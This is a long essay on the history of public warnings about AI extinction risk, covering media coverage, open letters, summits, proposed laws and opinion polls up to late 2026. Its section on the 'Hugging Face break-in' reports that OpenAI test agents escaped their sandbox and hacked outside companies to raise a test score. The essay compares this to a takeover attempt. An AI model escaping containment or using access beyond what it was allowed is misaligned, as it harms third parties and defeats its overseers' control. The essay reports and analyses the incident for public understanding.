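The 2014 coverage lasted longer than the coverage of Bill Joy had. The usual explanations are the fame of the people who spoke, the book from a university press, and the visible progress of AI. All three came within about two years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

The four scientists published in April and Musk spoke on CNBC in June, both before the book appeared, so it cannot have started the coverage. The book probably mattered more to readers who wanted to check an argument, such as researchers deciding whether to go to Puerto Rico. Gates also recommended it, and in January 2015 he said he did not understand why some people were not concerned.

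Hawking's fame helped the message travel further. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* had made much the same case in October 2013, and Jaan Tallinn had been giving talks about it since 2011, but neither received anything like the attention that Hawking got for one answer about his speech software.

Progress in AI is a likely reason that famous people took up the subject when they did. In 2012 a neural network built by Hinton and two students won the main contest in image recognition with an error rate of about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up, and large companies began hiring people who knew how to build such networks. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, said he wanted to keep an eye on what was going on. But the four scientists' article mostly cited products that newspaper readers were more likely to know than the image contest, such as self-driving cars, Siri and the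 IBM computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, which owed little to deep learning.

Dated articles could help separate the causes. If famous names drove the coverage, it should jump in the days after each statement, mention the speaker and then fall back. If progress drove it, warnings should also appear after technical results that no celebrity had commented on. DeepMind's February 2015 paper on a program that taught itself to play dozens of Atari video games would be a good test. Interviews with Musk, Gates and the scientists about what changed their minds would also help, though such memories are not very reliable.

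Bill Joy was also well known when he gave his warning in 2000, but there had been little recent progress in AI, and coverage soon faded. This rough comparison suggests that newspapers report the warning when someone famous gives it, and keep covering it if AI is advancing. Two cases are too few to be confident, especially since the attacks of September 2001 interrupted coverage of Joy's warning.

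Films seem to have followed public interest at least as much as they created it. When *Ex Machina* opened in New York and Los Angeles in April 2015, Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots* said that robot movies were taking over Hollywood. De Garis had also been right that the subject would reach cinemas, but it did so through different films than he had predicted and after newspapers had covered it.

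He did not become much better known as a result. An announcement copied to the blog laverneisgold advertised him as a guest on the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones's radio show for 19 February 2015. It mentioned Musk and Hawking, who were more famous, to show that his fears were respectable. Three years earlier, he had expected to help bring the issue to the public.

### A lizard and the planet Mars

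Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, answered the warnings in a blog post in November 2014. He called AI a tool, not a threat, and thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "in the next few hundred years". He wrote that, with spectacular luck, researchers might build AI with the intentionality of a lizard in thirty years. He thought people had mistaken real advances in one part of the field for progress towards a machine that has intentions.

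By March 2015 Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's deep-learning project, was chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu. He said that month that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought it might become a real problem, perhaps in hundreds of years, but that nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He also thought that talk of killer robots distracted people from the jobs that AI might soon eliminate.

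Both men were partly answering the newspapers' version of the argument. "Malevolent" and "evil" describe the Terminator, but Bostrom had taken care to show that a machine could be dangerous without being either. Brooks's claim about intentions is more relevant, because Bostrom's argument does require a machine that pursues a goal. But the machine need not have chosen that goal, or want anything in the way a lizard does.

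Russell replied to Brooks and others that experts are poor at predicting what will take centuries. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech the next morning and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a confident denial can quickly prove wrong, but not that the denials by Brooks and others would, because experts have also been right about many things that did not happen.

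Russell later also answered Ng. He said a closer comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they got there. Russell's comparison is better because nobody was trying to overcrowd Mars, but companies were already trying to build general AI, and DeepMind had said so openly.

As of 2026, Brooks's few hundred years have hardly begun, so nobody can call him wrong about them yet. His forecast of AI with a lizard's level of intention runs until 2044. Robots still do badly at much that a lizard does easily, such as moving over broken ground and finding its own food. But AI systems now write software, do advanced mathematics and work on an assigned task for hours, choosing their own intermediate steps. Very few people in 2014 would have described that as less than a lizard. Brooks can reply that none of this is intention, but if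 so, intention has turned out to matter less to the danger than he supposed.

Ng's suggestion of centuries has held up less well, since even cautious forecasters now mostly argue about decades. His practical claim, that there was nothing useful to do yet, was proved wrong sooner. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to teach a machine a goal that is hard to write down. A person watches pairs of short clips of the machine's behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. The machine learns to predict these choices, then practises the behaviour it predicts the person would prefer. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. Companies later used a version of the method to make chatbots follow instructions.

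Ng was right about one kind of early work, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's mathematical work on machines that did not yet exist. The method that worked had to be tried on real systems, which existed within about two years of his joke about Mars.

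## Public letters and government action, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The institute's 2015 letter had not mentioned extinction. This one asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". De Garis had been asking much the same question since 1989, but this letter had thousands of signatories.

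The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on sale. The letter cited other technologies that society had paused, including human cloning and the genetic modification of embryos. Those precedents are not very close, because few companies stood to make money from cloning people, while several of the richest companies in the world were competing to sell AI.

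Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total eventually passed 31,000. None of the leading laboratories paused for the six months it called for, and no government required them to. In July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

### Present harms

The first work in the letter's list of references was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They had argued that a language model strings words together from patterns in its training text, without reference to what the words mean. Within days, on 31 March 2023, they published a reply objecting to the letter. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as marking machine-made text and images so that people can recognise them. But they thought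 that hype about powerful digital minds overshadowed these proposals and drew attention away from companies that were already taking other people's work as training data, exploiting workers, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose how they build their systems and answer for the results.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, gave the usual answer two months later. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he said that governments and companies had to deal with misinformation and malicious use now, and also with the risk that future AIs could threaten human existence. Doing both is harder because parliaments have limited time to pass laws. There is some evidence about how extinction warnings affect readers, though not legislators. In survey experiments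 that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, people who read headlines about extinction did not become less worried about immediate harms.

An argument about attention also cannot settle whether the danger is real. On that question, Bender and her colleagues relied on their view that language models do not understand anything. But a system might do great damage without understanding in their sense, which is also a problem for Searle's similar objection in 1999. Their point about responsibility has held up better. If people discuss an AI system as a mind with its own intentions, they may forget to ask which company deployed it.

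### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The single-sentence statement declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. Meta's executives did not sign, according to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*.

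In 1960 experts at IBM answered Wiener by assuring newspaper readers that electronic brains would not take over the world. The heads of the leading AI companies now signed the warning themselves. It was a single sentence that committed them to nothing, unlike the call for a six-month pause, which they had not joined.

Hendrycks's organisation kept the statement short because it wanted worried experts to see how many others were worried. A researcher who thinks she is the only one may keep quiet, and she can see from a list of names that she is not. The list is therefore good evidence of what prominent people in the field were willing to say in public, but it doesn't show what they were willing to give up.

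Politicians took up the subject quickly. In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the sentence to the European Parliament.

### Bletchley Park

Sunak held his summit at Bletchley Park, where Good had worked under Turing. The UK government (2023) announced on 1 November that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had reached an agreement there.

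*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities". The governments then recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A commenter quoted in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a forum post, rated the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it did not mention an AI takeover. Readers who did not already know the argument that AI could take over might miss that the diplomats were referring to it.

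De Garis had called for a world conference on species dominance in his 1989 article. The Bletchley summit came close to being one 34 years later, though nothing suggests that its organisers had read him, and its declaration does not frame the question as he did. The summit also led to some work on AI safety. A minister told the UK Parliament that Britain had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems, and that Bengio would lead an international report on the science.

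Governments then lost much of their enthusiasm. Two days before the summit, President Biden had ordered companies to report safety tests on their most powerful models to the American government, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President J. D. Vance told the other delegations that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. A change of government explains these reversals better than stalled technical progress, de Garis's explanation for lulls, because AI was still improving fast.

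### A call for prohibition

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Governments should not lift the ban before there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could develop superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the six-month pause the institute had sought earlier, the ban had no fixed end date and might never be lifted.

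AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day. They included Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell, Prince Harry and the entrepreneur Richard Branson. The institute's newsletter listed an unusual political mix of signatories, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Some researchers at the leading laboratories signed, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not.

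The institute's newsletter reported almost 65,000 signatures soon after the launch, and the institute's list of letters has since shown 134,015. The count doesn't measure public opinion, because the signers were people who came across a web page and agreed with it.

No country has enacted such a prohibition. In September 2026, however, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, the bill would ban superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new agency to oversee the technology.

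### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing them with a cybersecurity exercise. They got onto the open internet, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that they hacked into at least two companies to try to score higher on the test. These included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and Modal Labs. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the agents were its own. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

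Bostrom had argued that a machine with almost any goal has reasons to seek resources and get around obstacles. The agents behaved somewhat like that, though they were pursuing only a test score. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of the 2017 method for training machines from human choices, discussed the case in lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He thought it had followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

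Those are large omissions, since an attack without them is not an attempt to displace anybody. But the incident made it much harder to repeat Samuel's 1960 reassurance that a machine cannot act until someone has instructed it how to proceed, because no one at OpenAI had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. The incident also blurred the line between present and future harms. Hugging Face was a real victim, and a company had run the test, as Bender and her colleagues would have pointed out.

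In July 2026 the break-in gave reporters a victim, a date and a company that admitted responsibility. The stories of 2000 and 2014 had depended on the fame of the speakers, with Joy making a forecast and Hawking answering a question about his speech software. Altman, who had long argued for building AI quickly, said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused some of its training, and he said on a podcast that society might need time to "harden" against what AI could now do.

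### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint letter to the American government. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The employees wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow beyond anyone's ability "to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

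The danger they described is Good's intelligence explosion. They did not mention the break-in, though it must have helped them get attention.

The letter's signers asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. They explained that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Some reporters missed this distinction. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI, while The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* correctly said that the letter did not call for a stop or a pause.

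*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects the letter's text and reactions to it. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both their companies endorsed it. The signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's and DeepMind's, according to one estimate based on LinkedIn staff numbers. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than these averages suggest. Employees who did not sign did not necessarily disagree with the letter.

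The signatories wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that people must slow down to survive. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and looked forward to a galaxy shared with "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences".

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter far too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. He particularly objected to the phrase "may need", calling it "weasely". thezvi partly agreed but thought that stronger wording would have lost too many signatories.

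He is probably right about the trade-off, which is visible in all these documents. Leaders of the top laboratories signed the extinction statement and "Pacing the Frontier", neither of which required them to stop anything. They did not sign the pause letter or the call for a prohibition, which would have required them to stop some of their work.

### Amodei's plan and the governments

On 12 September 2026 Amodei went further than the July letter. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies should now slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had become good enough at building its successors to speed up progress drastically since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face agents had shown what a badly behaved group could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over "the entire internet"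 with a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

Amodei still thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". This is a reasonable point about research, but it does not fully answer the pause letter, whose signatories had proposed to use the six months to write shared safety rules that independent experts would audit. Three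 years later, Amodei's own plan began with outside checks of that kind.

Two days after the essay appeared, the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy institute in Washington, published its experts' assessments in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), treating the subject much as it would an arms treaty. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council. On 25 September, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and regular talks with China. It called these the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

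On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Companies and governments each seemed to be waiting for the other to act. In July, employees of the AI companies had asked the government for tools to help the companies slow down together. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to slow down together, writing in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordination among the companies was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. But companies that agree to limit what they produce may break competition law, which is why Amodei wanted government support.

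Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law. Under the proposal, as summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model. A company that had built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. An official agency would set capability thresholds that a company could not cross without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei did not propose any figures.

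The waiting period would put a legal limit on the intelligence explosion Good described. If each new model has to wait 90 days before it can work on its successor, there can be at most about four such steps a year, or about six with a 60-day wait, however fast the models work. But each step could still be very large. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), complained that AI progress could still accelerate dramatically under these rules. Casar's answer was his and Sanders's bill. Sanders said that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes. Amodei had called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

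### Whether the warnings serve the companies

The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its web address whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. The suspicion is natural because a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and may hope for rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

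Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. A commentator in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one. Anthropic had also told investors about a delay in October, as a risk to its business, and was now telling the public about one as an example of responsibility. It had adopted its own waiting period, but of 14 days instead of the 60 to 90 it wanted in law. The shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, though the commentator conceded that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

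Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed with much of Amodei's essay but did not trust his company, Anthropic. He said that the one federal bill Anthropic had supported contained none of the strong measures Amodei described and would have overridden some state laws. If he is right, Anthropic's support for that bill is better evidence than the share price, because lobbying shows what a company wants when it has to choose.

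There are decent answers to the charge. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to the leading companies, so it would not burden smaller ones. The commentator himself believed Anthropic had delayed something, because a false statement to investors can bring legal penalties. The warning also does not come only from people with shares to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, Bengio is a university professor, and Butler and Wiener gave warnings long before there was an AI industry.

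It therefore makes sense to respond to the charge by verifying what companies promise, but not by dismissing what they fear. Evaluators with real access could do some of the verifying, provided that the company they are checking cannot remove them.

### Parties and violence

De Garis expected the public debate to produce political parties for his three camps, the Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs, and then assassinations and sabotage. Instead, existing politicians have brought Terran policies into a legislature. Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that a moratorium on new data centres was "going mainstream" among House Democrats. In November, after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence was arriving, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to ban it. But the concern is not confined to one party. Bannon and Rice had signed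 the same statement, and the president who refused to legislate had signed an accord on superintelligence. The left is also divided. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein answered Wang that no superintelligence was coming and that the danger was the "technofascists" in charge of the technology, a position outside de Garis's three camps.

Something like the division de Garis described appeared inside the industry. In December 2026 researchers and executives were arguing about "handoverism", the idea that people should eventually let AI systems take charge. thezvi wrote in *Being Against Handoverism* that executives at other companies accused many people at Anthropic of holding this view, and that Jan Leike, a senior researcher there, disavowed it. thezvi thought that most companies disliked the idea but had no better plan. The industry resembled de Garis's audiences, whose members felt torn,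 more than it resembled two armies. For example, viemccoy, whose pantheon of superintelligences makes him sound like a Cosmist, still signed a letter about slowing down.

In November 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of an alleged threat from a man once involved with the protest group Stop AI. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors said the suspect had written about the danger AI posed to humanity.

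An attack on the home of an AI company's chief executive is close to what de Garis described in 2008, and other incidents may be too. It is still far from his full forecast, because he expected the attackers to come from a large, panicking movement. In November 2026, opponents who organised in public held a March Against AI Extinction through London.

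## What newspaper counts and opinion surveys show

Newspapers have printed warnings about intelligent machines since 1863, but a few articles don't show how common the warnings were or how many readers believed them. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the computer scientists Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft searched every article in *The New York Times* from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million in all, and kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

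That left just over 8,000 paragraphs. Three paid raters read each one online and marked how closely it concerned AI, placed its attitude to AI's future on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and ticked any of 15 hopes and concerns it expressed. One of the concerns was losing control of powerful AI, with Skynet and *Ex Machina* as the examples. Fast and Horvitz dropped the irrelevant paragraphs, grouped the rest by article and calculated percentages for each year.

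Fast and Horvitz counted an article as expressing a concern if even one rater ticked that concern for one paragraph. They tested this rule on concern about military uses of AI. With a single vote, 81 per cent of the ticked paragraphs expressed the concern. Requiring two votes removed all the errors but lost 41 per cent of the correct cases. They kept the single-vote rule despite its errors because many of the concerns were so rare.

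### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

The paper's coverage of AI fell after 1987, when the industry failed to deliver on its promises, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It began to rise steeply in late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years, but the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. The number of such articles rose even faster, because the paper was also publishing many more articles about AI.

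The trend rests on few cases. Fast and Horvitz found 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. If raters made mistakes at the same rate here as they did with military uses, about 44 of those were wrong. The category could also include a film review, or an article that brought up the fear to dismiss it. A separate category, covering a singularity in which machines replace or kill people, is closer to species dominance, but the growth Fast and Horvitz describe is in the broader fear of losing control.

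The rise began more than four years before Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk gave their warnings in 2014. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, but they note that the rise followed new successes with neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, in California, where AI researchers debated whether to limit work that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel that held the meeting, so he had some interest in its effects. If the story did contribute to the rise, researchers helped cause it through their own professional association, without an advocacy group.

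The peak in attention around Bill Joy's 2000 article is hard to find in these data. Fast and Horvitz list sample keywords associated with AI articles in each period. Those for 2000 to 2004 include drones, vacuum cleaners and nanotechnology, one of Joy's three dangers. "Doomsday" appears only in the list for 2010 to 2015.

*The New York Times* is only one newspaper, and its readers are not typical Americans. As a check, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the rated paragraphs and ran it on five years of posts about AI on Reddit, a large discussion site. Fear of losing control rose there too, but this supports the newspaper finding only mildly, because Reddit's users may have been discussing the same news stories.

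The count does not support any conclusions about the early cases. Only short abstracts were available for 1956 to 1986, and 40 of them mentioned AI, the first in 1977. Another 247 mentioned robots, often meaning guided missiles or spacecraft. A search for these words would also miss much of the dispute between Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel, because newspapers in 1960 wrote about "electronic brains" and "machines that think".

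Other studies of the general tone of coverage have had mixed results. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, a 2024 analysis of news stories, reviews two of them. Garvey and Maskal found no negative bias in *The New York Times* between 1956 and 2018, while Nguyen and Hekman found that reporting in a wider set of outlets became gradually more negative during the 2010s. Both findings can be right, and most of a newspaper's articles on AI can be positive even if it mentions the loss of control more often than it used to.

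### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and coverage of AI increased enormously, including in outlets that had hardly written about it. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* reports that the tone also became more cautious and even alarmist. But almost any topic connected with AI would have received more space as total coverage grew, so a rising count of stories about extinction may reflect only that growth.

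*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted Swedish newspaper articles by whether their core argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. After ChatGPT's release, the number of short-term articles rose most, and long-term articles increased only modestly. Most articles had no core argument about risk. A breakdown by affiliation lists 11 long-term articles and 32 with no risk argument. In one long-term article, the writer accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity.

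A much larger study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 31,252 English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published from January 2022 to October 2024. It used a language model to identify the harms they described. Socioeconomic and environmental risks, which include lost jobs, came up most often. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other people misusing AI, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic harm.

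The study does not give a separate figure for extinction. It takes its list of risks from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database that groups machines pursuing their own goals with ordinary malfunctions. Counting the whole group would exaggerate how much newspapers write about machines displacing people. The sample also leans towards free websites, because Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they wanted, and many of the rest were behind paywalls.

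The Swedish and six-country studies suggest that extinction was a small part of AI coverage even after ChatGPT. Neither study goes past 2024, so they miss the Hugging Face break-in and the public letters of 2026, and extinction's share of coverage may have risen a good deal since. Most research of this kind covers the United States and western Europe, so a history based on it would probably overlook a Polish debate about Stanisław Lem.

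### From 2018 to 2025

Nobody polled the readers of Samuel Butler's letter or Good's paper. When Fast and Horvitz looked for surveys in 2016, they found only recent ones, including one from the British Science Association, which announced that one in three people believed the rise of AI was a threat to humanity.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then AI governance researchers at Oxford, published an early and more detailed American survey in January 2019. The polling company YouGov had questioned 2,000 adults for them in June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, and asked what its overall effect on humanity would be. Twelve per cent chose the worst of the five main answers, "extremely bad", which mentioned possible human extinction. Another 22 per cent thought the effect would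 be bad on balance, and 26 per cent thought it would be good.

At the time, about one American in eight expected something like the outcome that Good and Hawking had described. Respondents had to choose the result they expected, so the figure excludes anyone who thought extinction was unlikely but still worth worrying about.

Six years later the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, compared the views of the public with those of people who work on AI. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) reported that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 17 per cent of the public. Fifty-one per cent of the public were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, against 15 per cent of the experts. Pew surveyed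 5,410 adults for the public half in August 2024.

Pew found the public more worried than experts, although one might expect the opposite on the staged account, in which the warning starts with experts. The finding does not refute that account, because Pew surveyed AI specialists in general, and only a minority of them warn of extinction. These two questions also did not mention machines taking over, so someone could be "more concerned than excited" about losing a job or about schoolchildren no longer writing their own essays.

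Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about AI, producing one of the few series that track concern over time. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022. It rose to 52 per cent by August 2023 and then stayed almost level. It was 50 per cent in June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025).

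De Garis suggested in 2001 that the machines in people's own homes might make them worried, without any campaign to warn them. The jump in Pew's series fits this idea because it came in the first nine months after ChatGPT's release. But the call for a six-month pause and the one-sentence statement about extinction came out in the same months, and there was far more news about AI. Pew's figures cannot separate what people learned by using a chatbot from what they read. A survey that followed the same people through 2023 and recorded when each of them first used a chatbot might have separated the two.

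Concern also differs widely between countries. Pew asked the question in 25 countries in early 2025, and the median share who were more concerned than excited was 34 per cent. The share was about half in the United States and Italy but only 16 per cent in South Korea. South Koreans use a lot of advanced technology, so familiarity with technology does not by itself make people worry about it.

### Asking about the end of humanity

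In September 2026, three pollsters asked Americans about dangers from AI. Public First, a London research company, polled for the news organisation Politico, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the results. The other two pollsters were CBS News (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Yahoo News and YouGov had asked a similar question the previous autumn, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The table paraphrases the questions for which percentages are available.

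| Survey | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | June 2018; 2,000 US adults | What overall effect would high-level machine intelligence have on humanity? | 12% extremely bad, possibly extinction |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, in SmarterArticles | October 2025; 1,770 US adults | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Politico and Public First, in Blaze Media | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk of AI destroying humanity? | 17% almost certain; 20% significant; 26% moderate |
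| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very; 35% somewhat |

Polls have put the share of Americans who fear for the species at 12, 53, 63 and 73 per cent. Some of the increase since 2018 is probably real, because AI improved greatly in those years. But the last two polls came out within two weeks of each other, and samples of this size usually differ by only two or three points, so much of the gap between them must come from differences in the questions and in how people add up the answers.

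A person can count as worried in two polls and unworried in a third without changing their mind. A woman who thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned, since 5 per cent is a lot when everybody's life is at stake. She might call the same risk moderate in the Politico survey. If YouGov asked her how likely AI was to destroy humanity, she would have to answer "not likely".

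The 63 per cent figure from the Politico survey includes people who said "moderate". The Russian newspaper Kommersant counted them when it reported in a headline that 63 per cent of Americans believed an AI apocalypse was probable. Without them, the figure is 37 per cent. The 17 per cent who called destruction almost certain may not all have meant it literally. If they did, about one American adult in six expects the end of the species and mostly carries on as before. Some people in online surveys pick a strong answer to show how they feel, and others pick one without much thought.

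Survey results also depend on the remedies offered. In the Politico survey, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and 30 per cent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. In a CBS News survey of 2,051 adults, very few wanted to stop AI completely. These results are consistent if many Americans want slower development and will accept a pause when they are offered nothing milder.

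All three September polls followed weeks of alarming news, and Quinnipiac's report opens by mentioning the recent warnings about rogue agents. Pollsters ask about what is in the headlines, so they tend to measure fear near its height. Yet the share of respondents who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53 per cent in September, little changed from March, although the Hugging Face break-in had happened in between. People may separate their daily lives from the survival of the species, or they may have already made up their minds about AI.

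YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026. Concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives, moving from 45 to 44 per cent. These figures suggest that the later warnings convinced liberals much more than conservatives.

Other polls show a smaller divide. In the Politico survey, 17 per cent of both Trump and Harris voters called the destruction of humanity almost certain, and CBS News found that views of AI did not closely follow party. The polls define their groups differently, and people can call themselves conservative without having voted for Trump. It is too early to conclude that fear of AI has become a partisan belief.

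### Hearing, believing and ranking

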